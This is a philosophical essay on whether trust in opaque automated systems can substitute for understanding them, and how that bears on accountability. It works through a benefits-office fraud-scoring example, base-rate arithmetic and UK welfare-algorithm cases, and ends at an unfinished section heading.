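# Trust in automated systems as a substitute for understanding: blind trust and accountability

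## What opacity, understanding, trust and accountability mean

Trust in an automated system is a readiness to act on what the system produces without questioning it. This habit has spread along with the systems. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, lists loans, prison sentences, job advertisements and medical treatments among the things algorithms now help to decide, and often nobody involved can explain how a given result was reached. Critics say trust then becomes an excuse, because an institution that cannot explain a decision can point to the quality of its software instead. Defenders of such trust reply that people have always depended on things they do not understand, and that what matters is whether those things work. Philosophers, engineers and scholars of public administration have each worked on parts of this dispute, often using the same words in different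 senses.

Suppose a benefits office buys a fraud-detection system that scores each claimant's record from 0 to 100. When a score passes 80, a caseworker suspends payment until someone investigates. One claimant scores 87, her payments stop, and she asks why. The caseworker tells her that the system is reliable because ninety of every hundred claims that score above 80 turn out to be fraudulent.

That may well be true, but it doesn't answer her question, because the figure describes a hundred claims taken together. The caseworker could repeat it to all hundred claimants, including the ten honest ones, and none would learn anything specific to their own case. An answer would tell her that she changed her bank account twice in March, and that her score would otherwise have stayed below 80. She could then show that her bank moved the account without asking her, or that the record is wrong. The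 system's reliability bears on whether the office may act on high scores in general, but it doesn't explain her score. Nor would an explanation show that the system is reliable, since a system can be easy to explain but bad at finding fraud, or very accurate even though nobody can explain it.

The scoring software is an automated system in the broad sense that engineers use. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". An autopilot meets this definition, and so does a list of forty weighted rules that a civil servant typed into a spreadsheet. AI systems are one kind of automated system. Johnson explains that many of them, unlike other automated systems, learn from large sets of examples how to reach the desired output, so even their programmers may not know exactly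 how they reach it. The caseworker may not know which kind of system the office has bought.

### Three sources of opacity

A system is opaque when the people who depend on it cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why machine-learning algorithms are opaque. The first is secrecy, as when a vendor treats its scoring method as a trade secret or an office hides the method so that fraudsters cannot learn to evade it. The second is lack of training. A caseworker who cannot read code would not understand the system even if the vendor handed over every line. The third is complexity, where a model combines so many factors, so finely weighted, that its workings do not fit the way people reason, however skilled they are.

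A court can address secrecy by ordering a company to disclose its method, and an office can address a lack of expertise by hiring a statistician, but neither step helps much when the system itself is too complex to understand. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, describes secrecy as a political choice, comparable to state secrets and backroom deals, and distinguishes it from the opacity of deep-learning systems with up to billions of factors. Ferreira argues that people can know the broad outline of those systems, such as the learning method and the number of parameters, without being able to explain why a particular case came out as it did. The distinction matters in practice because an official who says that a score is too complex to explain may only be bound by a confidentiality clause.

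The most influential formal definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of science. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if a being of their kind could never know all of them. Humphreys had scientific simulations in mind, whose computations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to reproduce. Disclosure or study can remove the ordinary opacity that secrecy or lack of training produces, but not the essential opacity of a process too complex for anyone to grasp.

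Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition too narrow, and Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from a person's limits at all. Still, it is hard to do without Humphreys's idea that a system is opaque to a particular person at a particular time. "Nobody can explain the score" is a very different admission depending on whether it means nobody at the front desk, nobody in the office, nobody at the vendor, or nobody anywhere.

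### Knowing that a result is right and understanding why

Someone can know that an output is correct and have no idea why the system produced it. Philosophers have tried to say what understanding adds to knowledge, often using the example of a house fire, which Grimm, in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes*, adapts from Duncan Pritchard. A family comes home to find its house burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief tells him that the wiring was faulty. The boy now knows, on good authority, that faulty wiring caused the fire. Pritchard holds that he still does not understand why the house burned down, since he has no conception of how faulty wiring could start a fire.

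Alison Hills makes a similar point with a moral example. A person might accept from a reliable authority that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer under modern farming, and so have the correct reason, but be unable to apply it to fish or to animals farmed in better conditions.

Grimm proposes that understanding is grasping how one thing depends on another, and that people show it by answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. On this view, Pritchard underrates the boy's understanding. If the boy sees that sound wiring would have prevented the fire, he understands a little, and the fire chief understands much more. Grimm compares a cook who knows that onions make her eyes water with a chemist who knows which sulphur compounds are responsible and can therefore predict what another vegetable containing them would do.

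Some philosophers doubt that understanding requires any special mental ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports Kareem Khalifa's view that it draws on the ordinary abilities scientists use whenever they test one explanation against another. This dispute is about psychology, so the "what if" test can still serve as a practical measure of understanding.

The same test applies to a caseworker at the benefits office. If she has seen the accuracy figures, she knows that a high score is usually right. If the vendor tells her that the two changes of bank account raised this score, she is in roughly the same position as the boy after he talks to the fire chief. She understands the score better once she can say whether one change would have been enough, or whether a change that follows a house move counts for less. Until then, if she follows the score, she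 shows what Ferreira calls "mere conformity", which is doing as guidance directs without grasping what justifies it. A person who follows guidance and does grasp its justification shows "knowing conformity". A child who keeps away from a hot stove because his parents told him to is merely conforming, but he avoids the burn as surely as a child who knows about heat. Ferreira concludes that following guidance one cannot understand is often worthwhile, but he assumes that the guidance succeeds.

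Whether the caseworker could pass understanding on to the claimant is a separate question. Myles Burnyeat denied that telling people things transmits understanding in the way it transmits knowledge. Yet transmitting understanding seems easy in some cases. In an example of Grimm's, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person arrives late for a meeting and says "traffic", and the listener understands at once because they already know how traffic delays people. A claimant who hears about her two bank changes is in much the same position, whereas a printout of several hundred numerical weights would not add to her understanding.

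### Reliance and trust

To rely on something is to act in a way that succeeds only if the thing performs. Trust seems to be more than that. Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) began the modern philosophical discussion of the difference. Her example is a local shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. The neighbours may have to keep buying there. They can count on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's wish for profit to keep him careful, so they still rely on others whom they no longer trust. Trust, in Baier's view, is reliance on another's good will. A person who trusts someone accepts that the other could harm them but does not expect it.

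She tells the two apart by what happens when things go wrong. Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them. Betrayal is possible only where there was trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same point with an alarm clock, which can break but cannot betray its owner.

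Many philosophers agree with Baier that trust is reliance plus something else, but disagree with her about what else it requires. People trust strangers without supposing that the strangers bear them particular good will, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. Even the test of betrayal may have exceptions. Parents who lend a teenager the car, half expecting the teenager to abuse the favour but hoping that being trusted will teach some responsibility, will hardly feel betrayed if it goes badly. But these objections concern relations between people. Baier's account implies that nobody can trust a piece of software. If the score is wrong, the claimant can be disappointed in the system, but only the office or the vendor can have betrayed her.

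Engineers use "trust" in a different sense, for the frame of mind in which an operator leaves the autopilot on. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a machine or a person, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Their definition does not require good will. They distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. Observing whether someone uses a system therefore does not establish whether she trusts it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on. A caseworker may think the scores are worthless and suspend payments anyway, because her manager keeps count of the high scores she does not act on.

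Lee and See also write that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for a complete understanding to be practical. In this tradition, then, trust already substitutes for understanding, and the question is whether the trust fits what the system can do. Their definition best fits a person who relies on a machine for her own goals and at her own risk, as a pilot does. It fits the benefits office less well, because the caseworker trusts the system but the claimant goes without the money if it is wrong.

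Trust in a machine can be defined as relying on it with a settled disposition not to question it. This definition falls between Baier's and the engineers', and is more useful for machines than either. It allows that people can trust software, and it includes the tendency not to question that worries critics. Some philosophers would add that whoever is trusted must be able to take responsibility, which would rule software out again.

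### Accountability

The word "accountability" goes back to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed, and royal agents listed it in the Domesday Books. Bovens uses this history in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) to show how far the relationship has reversed, with authorities now accounting to citizens. In a benefits office, accountability still runs both ways, because the claimant must account for her income and the office must account for how it treats her.

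Bovens complains that "accountability" has become "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he defines it narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office.

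In the first, the actor tells the forum what it did and, especially after a failure, explains and justifies it. In the second, the forum questions the actor about whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records a small example of both. On 9 October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion investigators had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister, Lilian Greenwood, replied on 22 October that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". She gave none of the rates, and went on to cite the department's savings target of £14.6 billion and the overall level of benefit fraud, 2.2%. Because of the word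 "directly", her answer does not rule out an arrangement like the one in the example, where a score prompts a member of staff to act. An MP can ask a further question to find out, an option that readers of a press release do not have.

The third stage is judgement. In June 2026 the National Audit Office found that the UK tax department had been right to look for innovative solutions in a crackdown on Child Benefit fraud but had made errors, partly because of staffing problems (Civil Service World, *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, 2026). Bovens observes that audit bodies usually cannot enforce their own recommendations and leave that to parliament. He still counts them as forums, because the consequences may come from elsewhere and may be informal, such as the discomfort of explaining oneself on television. But he insists that consequences must be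 possible, since otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. Transparency falls short of accountability for the same reason. If the office published its scoring code, it might help a forum, but nobody in particular would have to examine it.

Johnson accepts most of this account but objects to one part. Bovens describes practices in which the actor already accepts that it owes an explanation. Read strictly, this would mean that an official who sees no such duty is not accountable, so nobody could ever defy accountability. Johnson instead treats accountability as a practice that can be partly established, in which public demands for an explanation help to create the duty to give one. She thinks accountability for algorithms is at this stage, and that the debate has focused too much on making algorithms transparent and too little on who must answer to whom. She cites a principle of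 the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, under which institutions should answer for decisions made by the algorithms they use, "even if it is not feasible to explain in detail" how the results arise. The benefits office can explain why it bought the system, how it tested it, why it set the threshold at 80 and why it stops payments before anyone has investigated, even if it doesn't understand any of the scores.

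Accountability in this sense differs from blame. Blaming people means holding them at fault, whereas a forum that hears an actor's account may approve of what the actor did. A caseworker who followed her instructions carefully may deserve no blame for a wrongful suspension and still have to explain it. The difference matters for automated systems because some of the harm they do may leave a "responsibility gap", in which it seems unfair to blame anyone. Accountability also differs from legal liability, which settles who must compensate for a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people frequently confuse liability with responsibility as a whole. The office could compensate the claimant in full without ever telling her why it stopped her money.

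The office's account of its own conduct covers the purchase, the testing and the threshold, but it doesn't answer her question about her own score. To answer that, somebody has to understand how the score came about or admit that nobody does. When may trust in a system take the place of understanding it, and what then happens to the duty to answer?

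## What makes trust blind and what makes it warranted

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen defines trust as reliance without questioning and regards the habit as both indispensable and dangerous. Everyone relies on things this way all day long, so it is hard to call the habit a fault in itself. Critics of automated decisions have a point about the danger, but they tend to see only that.

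### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen's main example is rock climbing. A novice climber has read that modern ropes do not break in ordinary use, but when she hangs from one she still wonders whether it will hold. She relies on the rope, since her life depends on it, but she doesn't trust it yet. Nguyen describes a training method, devised by Arno Ilgner, for building that trust. The climber goes a little above her last anchor point and jumps off, over and over, until falling bores her. Then she does the same from slightly higher. She already had good reasons to think the rope safe, but the practice lets her stop thinking about it and attend to the climb.

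Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes is in the novice's position. He has to rely on the ground, but he checks it before each step, and if it gives way he is glum rather than shocked. On a pavement, he doesn't think about the ground. Nguyen noticed the same difference in himself after another driver hit his car head-on. He still thought as well of the average driver and depended on other drivers just as much, but he could not stop wondering whether they were reliable.

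On Nguyen's account, someone who trusts a thing to do a job is disposed to accept immediately that it will do it and to deflect doubts about that acceptance. He compares trust to a settled intention. A person who has decided where to have dinner does not reconsider because her bank balance has shifted slightly, but she does if the restaurant catches fire. Trust likewise withstands small reasons for doubt but not large ones. It also comes in degrees and usually covers only a particular function, so a patient can trust her doctor about medicine without trusting him to play jazz.

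People need such trust because their attention is limited. Nobody can hold a long argument in mind, so a person working through one has to rely on her earlier conclusions without remembering the reasons for them. If she rechecked each one, she would never finish. Nguyen thinks that when people trust other people and tools, they rely on them without checking, as they already do with their own memory. A caseworker who checked the office calculator's arithmetic each time she used it would get through few claims.

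Someone who trusts a source in this way can still question how reliable it is in general. Nguyen imagines a scientist, Esi, who studies how memory fails and accepts that her own must fail too. She still trusts her memory as long as she doesn't question what she remembers about breakfast or the time of her doctor's appointment. The climber, likewise, may have inspected the rope thoroughly before she stopped thinking about it. An office can divide these roles, with caseworkers accepting each score while a statistician tests the scoring system every month.

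Nguyen warns that trusting a tool lets others influence what we do. He and his spouse keep a shared shopping list online, and whoever is in the shop buys whatever is on it. This saves effort because neither of them checks the entries, but it also means Google could add or delete an item and one of them would act on the change. With complicated technology, people may also have little idea what is influencing them. Google built its search engine from modules that thousands of researchers and institutions supplied, and those modules rely on others. All of them can be revised, so the way the search engine works can change while its users' habits stay the same. Nguyen calls people who adopt such tools too readily technologically gullible. A benefits office that adopts a vendor's score likewise lets the vendor's choices into its own decisions. The vendor's next update could change who loses money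 without anyone at the office deciding that it should.

Blind trust must involve more than ceasing to question. Early automation researchers located the fault in the operator's state of mind. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports that Knee and Schryver used "blind reliance" for an operator's acceptance of what a machine does without questioning its intent or motives. By that standard, a climber who inspected her rope last week and a climber who found his in a skip are both blind if neither is worried. They differ because only her trust is based on an inspection of the rope.

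### How well trust fits the system

Lee and See describe the fit between trust and a system in three ways, one of which is *calibration*, the match between how much someone trusts a system and what it can do. Overtrust leads people to misuse a system. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads people to neglect a system that would have helped, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

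*Resolution* is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between better and worse systems. A manager who rates her trust at seven out of ten for software that is right 60% of the time, and eight out of ten for software that is right 99% of the time, has poor resolution because her trust increases with accuracy, but far too little.

*Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of a system or a particular time. A ship's crew might have good reason to trust a navigation system over a whole season and still need to notice that it has failed this afternoon. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) quote Robert Hoffman, who is sure that his word processor will handle simple documents and equally sure that it will crash when a document gets long or has several high-resolution images. They conclude that trust in an AI system always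 concerns a particular "contract", something the system is supposed to do in a given setting, and that people should state the contract before they argue about the trust. They imagine a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time overall but much more often right about some groups of applicants than others. A lender who knows which groups those are can trust the model for them and ignore it for everyone else.

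Trust can match a system's trustworthiness by luck, so Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* when the system's trustworthiness causes it. For example, a company with a large budget is likely to build both an accurate model and an attractive interface, so a user who trusts the model because of the interface will often be right. But if an engineer made the model worse without changing the interface, that user's trust would stay the same, while a user who trusted the model because of its record would lose confidence as the errors mounted. To measure warranted trust, Jacovi and colleagues propose recording how much people trust a system, making the system better or worse, and recording their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it was warranted. They also cite a study by Ghassemi and colleagues in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly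 raising their accuracy.

Not everyone thinks the cause of trust matters. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 studies and found researchers using "calibrated", "appropriate", "warranted" and "justified" trust in overlapping and sometimes conflicting senses. In their own scheme, trust is appropriate when a person's belief about how trustworthy a system is matches how trustworthy it actually is, so trust can be appropriate without being warranted. For example, a shopper may trust an online shop because its website looks good, with no evidence about the products, and the shop may deserve that trust. A match is enough for one purchase, but a benefits office will use its software on thousands of people for years, during which the software, the claimants and the fraudsters will all change. If the office's trust matches the software's trustworthiness only by luck, the office has no reason to expect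 its trust to adjust to those changes.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two ways a system's trustworthiness can cause trust. People may follow the system's reasoning and find it sound, as when a doctor cites respectable studies for her advice. Or they may judge the system by its results, as when a doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses. The second kind of trust requires no understanding of how the system works, so trust in an opaque system can be warranted. But it is warranted only if the system was tested on cases like those it will handle in use, and if a system that cannot do the job would fail the test. People who cannot carry out such an evaluation themselves can still rely on an expert who has.

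### A test for blind trust

For Jacovi and colleagues, trust is warranted when it exists because the system is reliable for the task and would fall if the system were unreliable. Blind trust can then be defined as trust that would stay the same if the system were unreliable, because no check, by the user or anyone else, would reveal the failure.

The definition includes other people's checks because nobody can check everything. Defining blind trust in terms of checks also separates blindness from obstinacy, since a manager who reads a damning audit and leaves the system running has seen the failure and should be criticized for ignoring it. A check only helps if its result reaches someone who will act on it, so a vendor's list of known faults does nothing for the office if the vendor never shares it. Timing also matters, because if auditors come once a year, the office may be blind for up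 to twelve months to a fault that appears the day after they leave.

Whether trust is blind depends as much on the arrangements around a person as on her attitude. An airline passenger may know nothing about aircraft and never wonder about the one she is boarding, yet by this definition her trust is not blind. If the aircraft were unsafe, inspectors would probably find the defect and ground it, so her trust depends on the aircraft's condition through the inspectors' work. If they signed the forms without looking, her trust would be blind, even though nothing in her mind would be different.

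A landlord who screens tenants with an app because his brother-in-law uses it trusts it blindly, even if the app is excellent. Nobody he would hear from has ever tested it, and he would feel no differently if it were bad. Since the app is good, his trust is well calibrated, and Mehrotra and colleagues would call it appropriate. Reliabilists, who hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, might even approve of his beliefs about his tenants. He has come to no harm, but Jacovi and colleagues accept that trust can be unwarranted and never betrayed, and he has no protection if the next update makes the app worse. He can't count on the market to drive out bad apps, because landlords never find out how the applicants they turned away would have behaved. An app that rejected good tenants at random could keep its reputation for years.

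People can also trust a system blindly when they understand it. Imagine that the engineer who designed a scoring system could explain any score it produced. In June another department changes the format of its address records, and half of them load as blanks, which the system treats as suspicious. The engineer would spot the problem within minutes if she looked, but she doesn't look because she knows the design is good, and nobody else checks. Her knowledge would have helped her notice an unsound method while she was building the system, but it can't reveal the faulty records unless she checks them. She has good reason to trust the design, but she is trusting June's scores blindly. Experts can also develop unwarranted trust in the first place. Jacovi and colleagues cite experiments by Kaur and others in which data scientists did so despite some grasp of the mathematics.

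The hardest case is a user who checks only the outputs he dislikes. A caseworker who believes that fraud is everywhere accepts high scores without checking them, but reviews the file when someone he suspects gets a low score. He probably checks more than anyone else in the office. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence, does not fully describe him, because he readily overrules the system. His checks would reveal frauds that the system missed, but never an honest claimant it wrongly flagged. If wrongful flags doubled, he would trust the flags as much as before, so his trust is blind only to that kind of error. His checking also misleads him. Every mistake he finds is a missed fraud, so he will conclude that the office should lower its threshold. The definition has to apply to each kind of error separately, much as Lee and See want trust to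 be specific to each function.

### What "95% accurate" warrants

The caseworker in the benefits office told the claimant that 90 of every 100 high-scoring claims are fraudulent. Suppose she had misread the vendor's figures. The vendor had advertised the system as 95% accurate and promised that it catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags only 5% of honest claims. Of the office's 10,000 claims, 2%, or 200, are fraudulent. The system catches 180 of them, but it also flags 5% of the 9,800 honest claims, or 490.

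| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The system is right about 180 frauds and 9,310 honest claims, which is 9,490 of the 10,000 claims, so the vendor's 95% is fair. But only 180 of its 670 flags, about 27%, are right. Nearly three honest people lose their payments for every fraudster who does. The caseworker had confused the share of frauds that the system flags, which is 90%, with the share of flags that are frauds.

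The two shares differ so much because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, and a small percentage of a large group can exceed a large percentage of a small one. If *p* is the proportion of all claims that are fraudulent, the proportion of flags that are right is

0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

With *p* at 2%, this comes to 27%. In an office where 20% of claims were fraudulent, 82% of the same software's flags would be right, although its overall accuracy would be slightly lower, at 94%. For the caseworker's statement to be true in her own office, a system that still caught 180 frauds could wrongly flag at most 20 of the 9,800 honest claims, or about 0.2%.

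Overall accuracy is a poor guide here for another reason. An accuracy of 95% looks less impressive when an office without the software could be right 98% of the time by treating every claim as honest, even though it would catch no fraud.

The system is still useful. A flagged claim is about thirteen times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim picked at random. To find 180 frauds, investigators would have to examine around 9,000 randomly selected claims, but only 670 flagged ones. The office therefore has good reason to trust the flags when choosing which files to open. A flagged claimant can provide a bank statement in a few minutes. But stopping her money before anyone has looked at her file treats the flag as a finding of fraud, which the figures do not support. In the terms that Jacovi and colleagues use, selecting claims to check and identifying fraud are two different contracts, and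 the software can fulfil only the first.

If investigators record the outcome of every suspension, someone will notice the caseworker's mistake within months, because most of the flags will turn out to be wrong. But the office may never find out if it treats each suspension that nobody appeals as a confirmed fraud. The 20 missed frauds will also stay hidden unless the office examines some unflagged claims.

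A gap of this sort appeared in Britain's Housing Benefit, which helps people pay their rent. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) justified the national use of a risk-scoring algorithm by citing a pilot in which two in three of the "high risk" cases that staff reviewed were receiving the wrong amount. After three years of use, Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, obtained the department's data and found that the share had been one in three. As the formula implies, the share would have fallen even if the software worked as well as before, provided that wrong payments were less common among claimants at large than in the pilot. But anyone who still trusted the flags because of the pilot was trusting them too much.

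For another of its systems, the department has a check that could catch such a decline. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record, describes software that rates the risk of requests for an advance on a first benefit payment. Requests rated high risk go to a member of staff, who decides whether to pay. The minister's word "directly" left room for this sort of arrangement. The department mixes in randomly chosen requests as a control group, and staff see no risk rating and do not know when a referral came from the model. In 2024/25 the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as random selection. If it became no better than guessing, that ratio would fall towards one, and the department could see this without being able to explain a single rating.

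The check compares the model's referrals with staff decisions, so it would miss any mistake that the staff share with the model. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common fraud is. "Three times" would mean that 6% of flags were correct if one request in fifty were fraudulent, and 60% if one in five were. DWP withheld the model's architecture, its training data and how often staff use it, citing freedom of information law. Members of the public are therefore in much the same position as the airline passenger would be if the airline employed the inspectors.

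An overall ratio can also hide differences between groups. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment of the same software, compares how often the model flagged people with how often staff then confirmed fraud. People under 35 were more likely than those aged 35 to 44 to be flagged, and the flags were more likely to be right. The model also flagged people in other age groups more often, but those flags were right less often. It flagged foreign nationals more often than UK nationals, though staff were no more likely to reject their flagged requests. The department judged there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment, kept the model running and promised to retrain it.

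The department found those disparities because it had the data to look for them. Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could measure, since too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. If the model had been wrong far more often about one ethnic or religious group, this analysis would not have revealed it. An official who relied on the analysis could have warranted trust in the model's ability to find fraud while trusting blindly that it treated ethnic and religious groups fairly.

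## The argument that trust becomes an excuse for not explaining

Suppose the benefits office chose its software well. A statistician tests the flags every month, nearly all of them are right, and the office would drop the software if it got worse. The claimant who scored 87 still doesn't know why her payments stopped. Critics of automated decisions think that offices like this one stop looking for an answer because they can offer the system's good name instead. Their argument has five premises:

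1. Whoever exercises power over other people owes them an account of how they use it.
2. Nobody can give that account unless someone understands how the decision came about, or can find out.
3. An institution that adopts an opaque system loses the ability to find out, or the motive to keep that ability.
4. People then accept "the system is trusted" in place of the account.
5. The system cannot answer for the decision itself.

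The critics conclude that the appeal to trust leaves the duty unmet and hides who owes it.

This argument differs from the charge of blind trust because it applies even when the system makes no mistakes. An office can have good reason to trust its software and still use that trust to avoid explaining itself. The argument also combines a moral claim about what powerful people owe others with empirical claims that opaque systems reduce the ability to explain and that people accept trust in place of explanation. Philosophers can debate the moral claim in general terms, but the empirical claims depend on how institutions behave, and some offices may behave better than others.

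### Four barriers to accountability

Much of the support for the argument goes back to 1996, when the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that societies were losing the habit of answering for harm as they handed more work to computers. In her view, an accountable person steps forward to answer for harm that is her fault, and she feared that where computers were involved, often nobody would, either from honest confusion or to avoid blame. She described four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning has made those barriers higher.

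One barrier is that many people build a system. At the vendor that supplies the benefits office, one team might decide how to turn suspicion of fraud into a number and collect past cases for the system to learn from. Another team trains dozens of versions and keeps the one that does best on a test, and a third monitors how it performs in use. Part of the system may be a general-purpose model from a large technology company. If a score is wrong, each group can blame another. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless call tracing such harms "an addressable technical challenge", so the confusion over who is responsible need not be permanent.

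Developers can also dismiss errors as bugs, which they treat as a natural hazard of programming. Better debugging tools can turn a once excusable fault into a negligent one, but machine learning has made errors easier to excuse, because engineers expect a model to get some cases wrong. They are even suspicious of a model that scores 100%, since it probably fits its training examples too closely. A developer can then describe almost any single mistake as normal.

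The barrier closest to the argument about trust is using the computer as a scapegoat. Nissenbaum observed that once people have found one explanation for an error, they tend to underestimate the part humans played in it. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet played an active part in the death but had no intent.

Cooper and colleagues show how a true statement about accuracy can serve the same purpose. They imagine engineers who correctly claim that a system for detecting tumours is right 94% of the time. Out of 1,000 scans, it gets about 60 wrong. When one of those 60 patients complains, the engineers can say that the system is performing as expected, without mentioning that people decided 94% was good enough. If the patient replies that an average does not excuse her own misdiagnosis, the engineers can call it a bug, and if she objects to that, they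 can go back to the average. The caseworker did the same when she answered a question about one claim with a figure about a hundred claims.

Companies have used this defence in practice. Journalists reported racial bias in Northpointe's tool for rating criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. According to Cooper and colleagues, the company blamed the mathematical conflict between different definitions of fairness instead of admitting a mistake, and cited a measure that showed no bias. The definitions do conflict, but someone still had to choose which one the tool would satisfy.

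Nissenbaum's remaining barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Cooper and colleagues add that some companies refuse independent audits, citing trade secrecy, and that some blame the user, as Tesla has done after accidents involving its Autopilot. A vendor could similarly blame the caseworker, saying she should have read the file before acting on the score.

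These barriers help to explain how an institution can lose track of who knows what, and why people settle for a poor answer. They support the argument best where something has gone wrong, since Nissenbaum was concerned with blame for harm. But a claimant whose payments the office correctly stopped may also want to know why, even though nobody is to blame. Cooper and colleagues therefore combine Nissenbaum's view with Bovens's, in which an actor can owe a forum an explanation even if it did nothing wrong. They also write that the barriers come from how companies make and sell software and from the mystique around computers, not necessarily from software itself. If so, an institution that adopts an opaque system risks losing its ability to explain, but the loss isn't inevitable.

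### Three forms of the excuse

"The system is trusted" leaves out who trusts it. In practice the excuse takes several forms, and different people use them.

A caseworker might say that she doesn't need to know how a scoring tool works. She is often right, because no office could function if all its staff had to understand every tool. It becomes a problem when everyone says the same. The caseworker assumes that her manager understands the scores, the manager assumes that the purchasing team asked about them, and the purchasing team assumes that the vendor knows, but the vendor has only test results. Each has a respectable reason for not knowing, and the claimant can go from one to the next without finding anyone who can explain the scores. A simple way to tell an excuse from an honest division of labour is to ask the caseworker who does understand them. The division is honest if she can name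 someone the claimant can reach.

The claim that "the computer decided" is false in the benefits office. The software produced a score of 87, but managers chose to act on scores above 80 and to stop payments before anyone had investigated. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this kind of evasion agency laundering in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. Someone launders their agency when they obscure their own moral responsibility by having a technology take some action, and let the technology keep others from demanding an account of the bad results. The word "let" means the definition covers more than lying. A manager who never blames the computer may still be laundering his agency if he is content for claimants to complain about "the system" instead of him.

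An official who says "it was certified" has a better case, because a certificate can be good evidence that software works. But, like the accuracy figure, it does not explain why the claimant's payments stopped. A certificate is also only as reliable as the checks behind it. The Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for open data, gives an example from aviation. National regulators generally did not re-certify aircraft that the US regulator had approved, because they trusted its oversight. A regulator could therefore have said that an aircraft was certified without ever having examined it. After the scandal over the Boeing 737 MAX, regulators around the world asked to certify the aircraft themselves.

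### Which decisions call for an account

Not every exercise of power calls for an account. Someone who chooses which films a streaming service recommends has a little power over what people watch, but nobody wants a hearing about it. Accountability can also do harm. In ancient Athens, according to Cranefield and Oren's *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), elected officials had to defend their record in public ten times a year and survive a vote each time. A jury could try those who lost, and exile or execute them. Few people would want to run a benefits office that way. Milder forms of accountability also affect behaviour. The paper cites March and Olsen's observation that people who expect to answer for their decisions pay more attention to irrelevant matters, become more cautious about change and take fewer risks. And if a benefits office told every claimant exactly what raised her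 score, fraudsters would learn what to avoid.

A more defensible premise would cover only power that can seriously harm people who have no easy way to avoid it. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, draws a similar line for AI, arguing that the case for trusting a system has to become stronger as the system gains power to change things and as the changes become harder to undo. Software that can alter records needs many more controls than software that only summarizes them. The premise would cover suspending a benefit, since a claimant may miss her rent before anyone reviews her case and can't take her claim elsewhere. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, adds the democratic concern that citizens who cannot follow how a government reaches its decisions are less able to scrutinize its power.

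Some methods need to be kept secret, but that is more a reason to limit who hears an explanation than to withhold it from everyone. Cooper and colleagues include lawyers, journalists, elected officials and regulators among those who may demand an explanation on behalf of the people affected. An office could explain its scoring method to an inspector in confidence and tell the claimant only enough to let her challenge the decision.

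With this narrower premise, the argument no longer applies to the streaming service's use of a system that its staff cannot explain. It still applies to most of the decisions that worry critics, such as those about loans, prison sentences and benefits.

### Whether an account requires understanding

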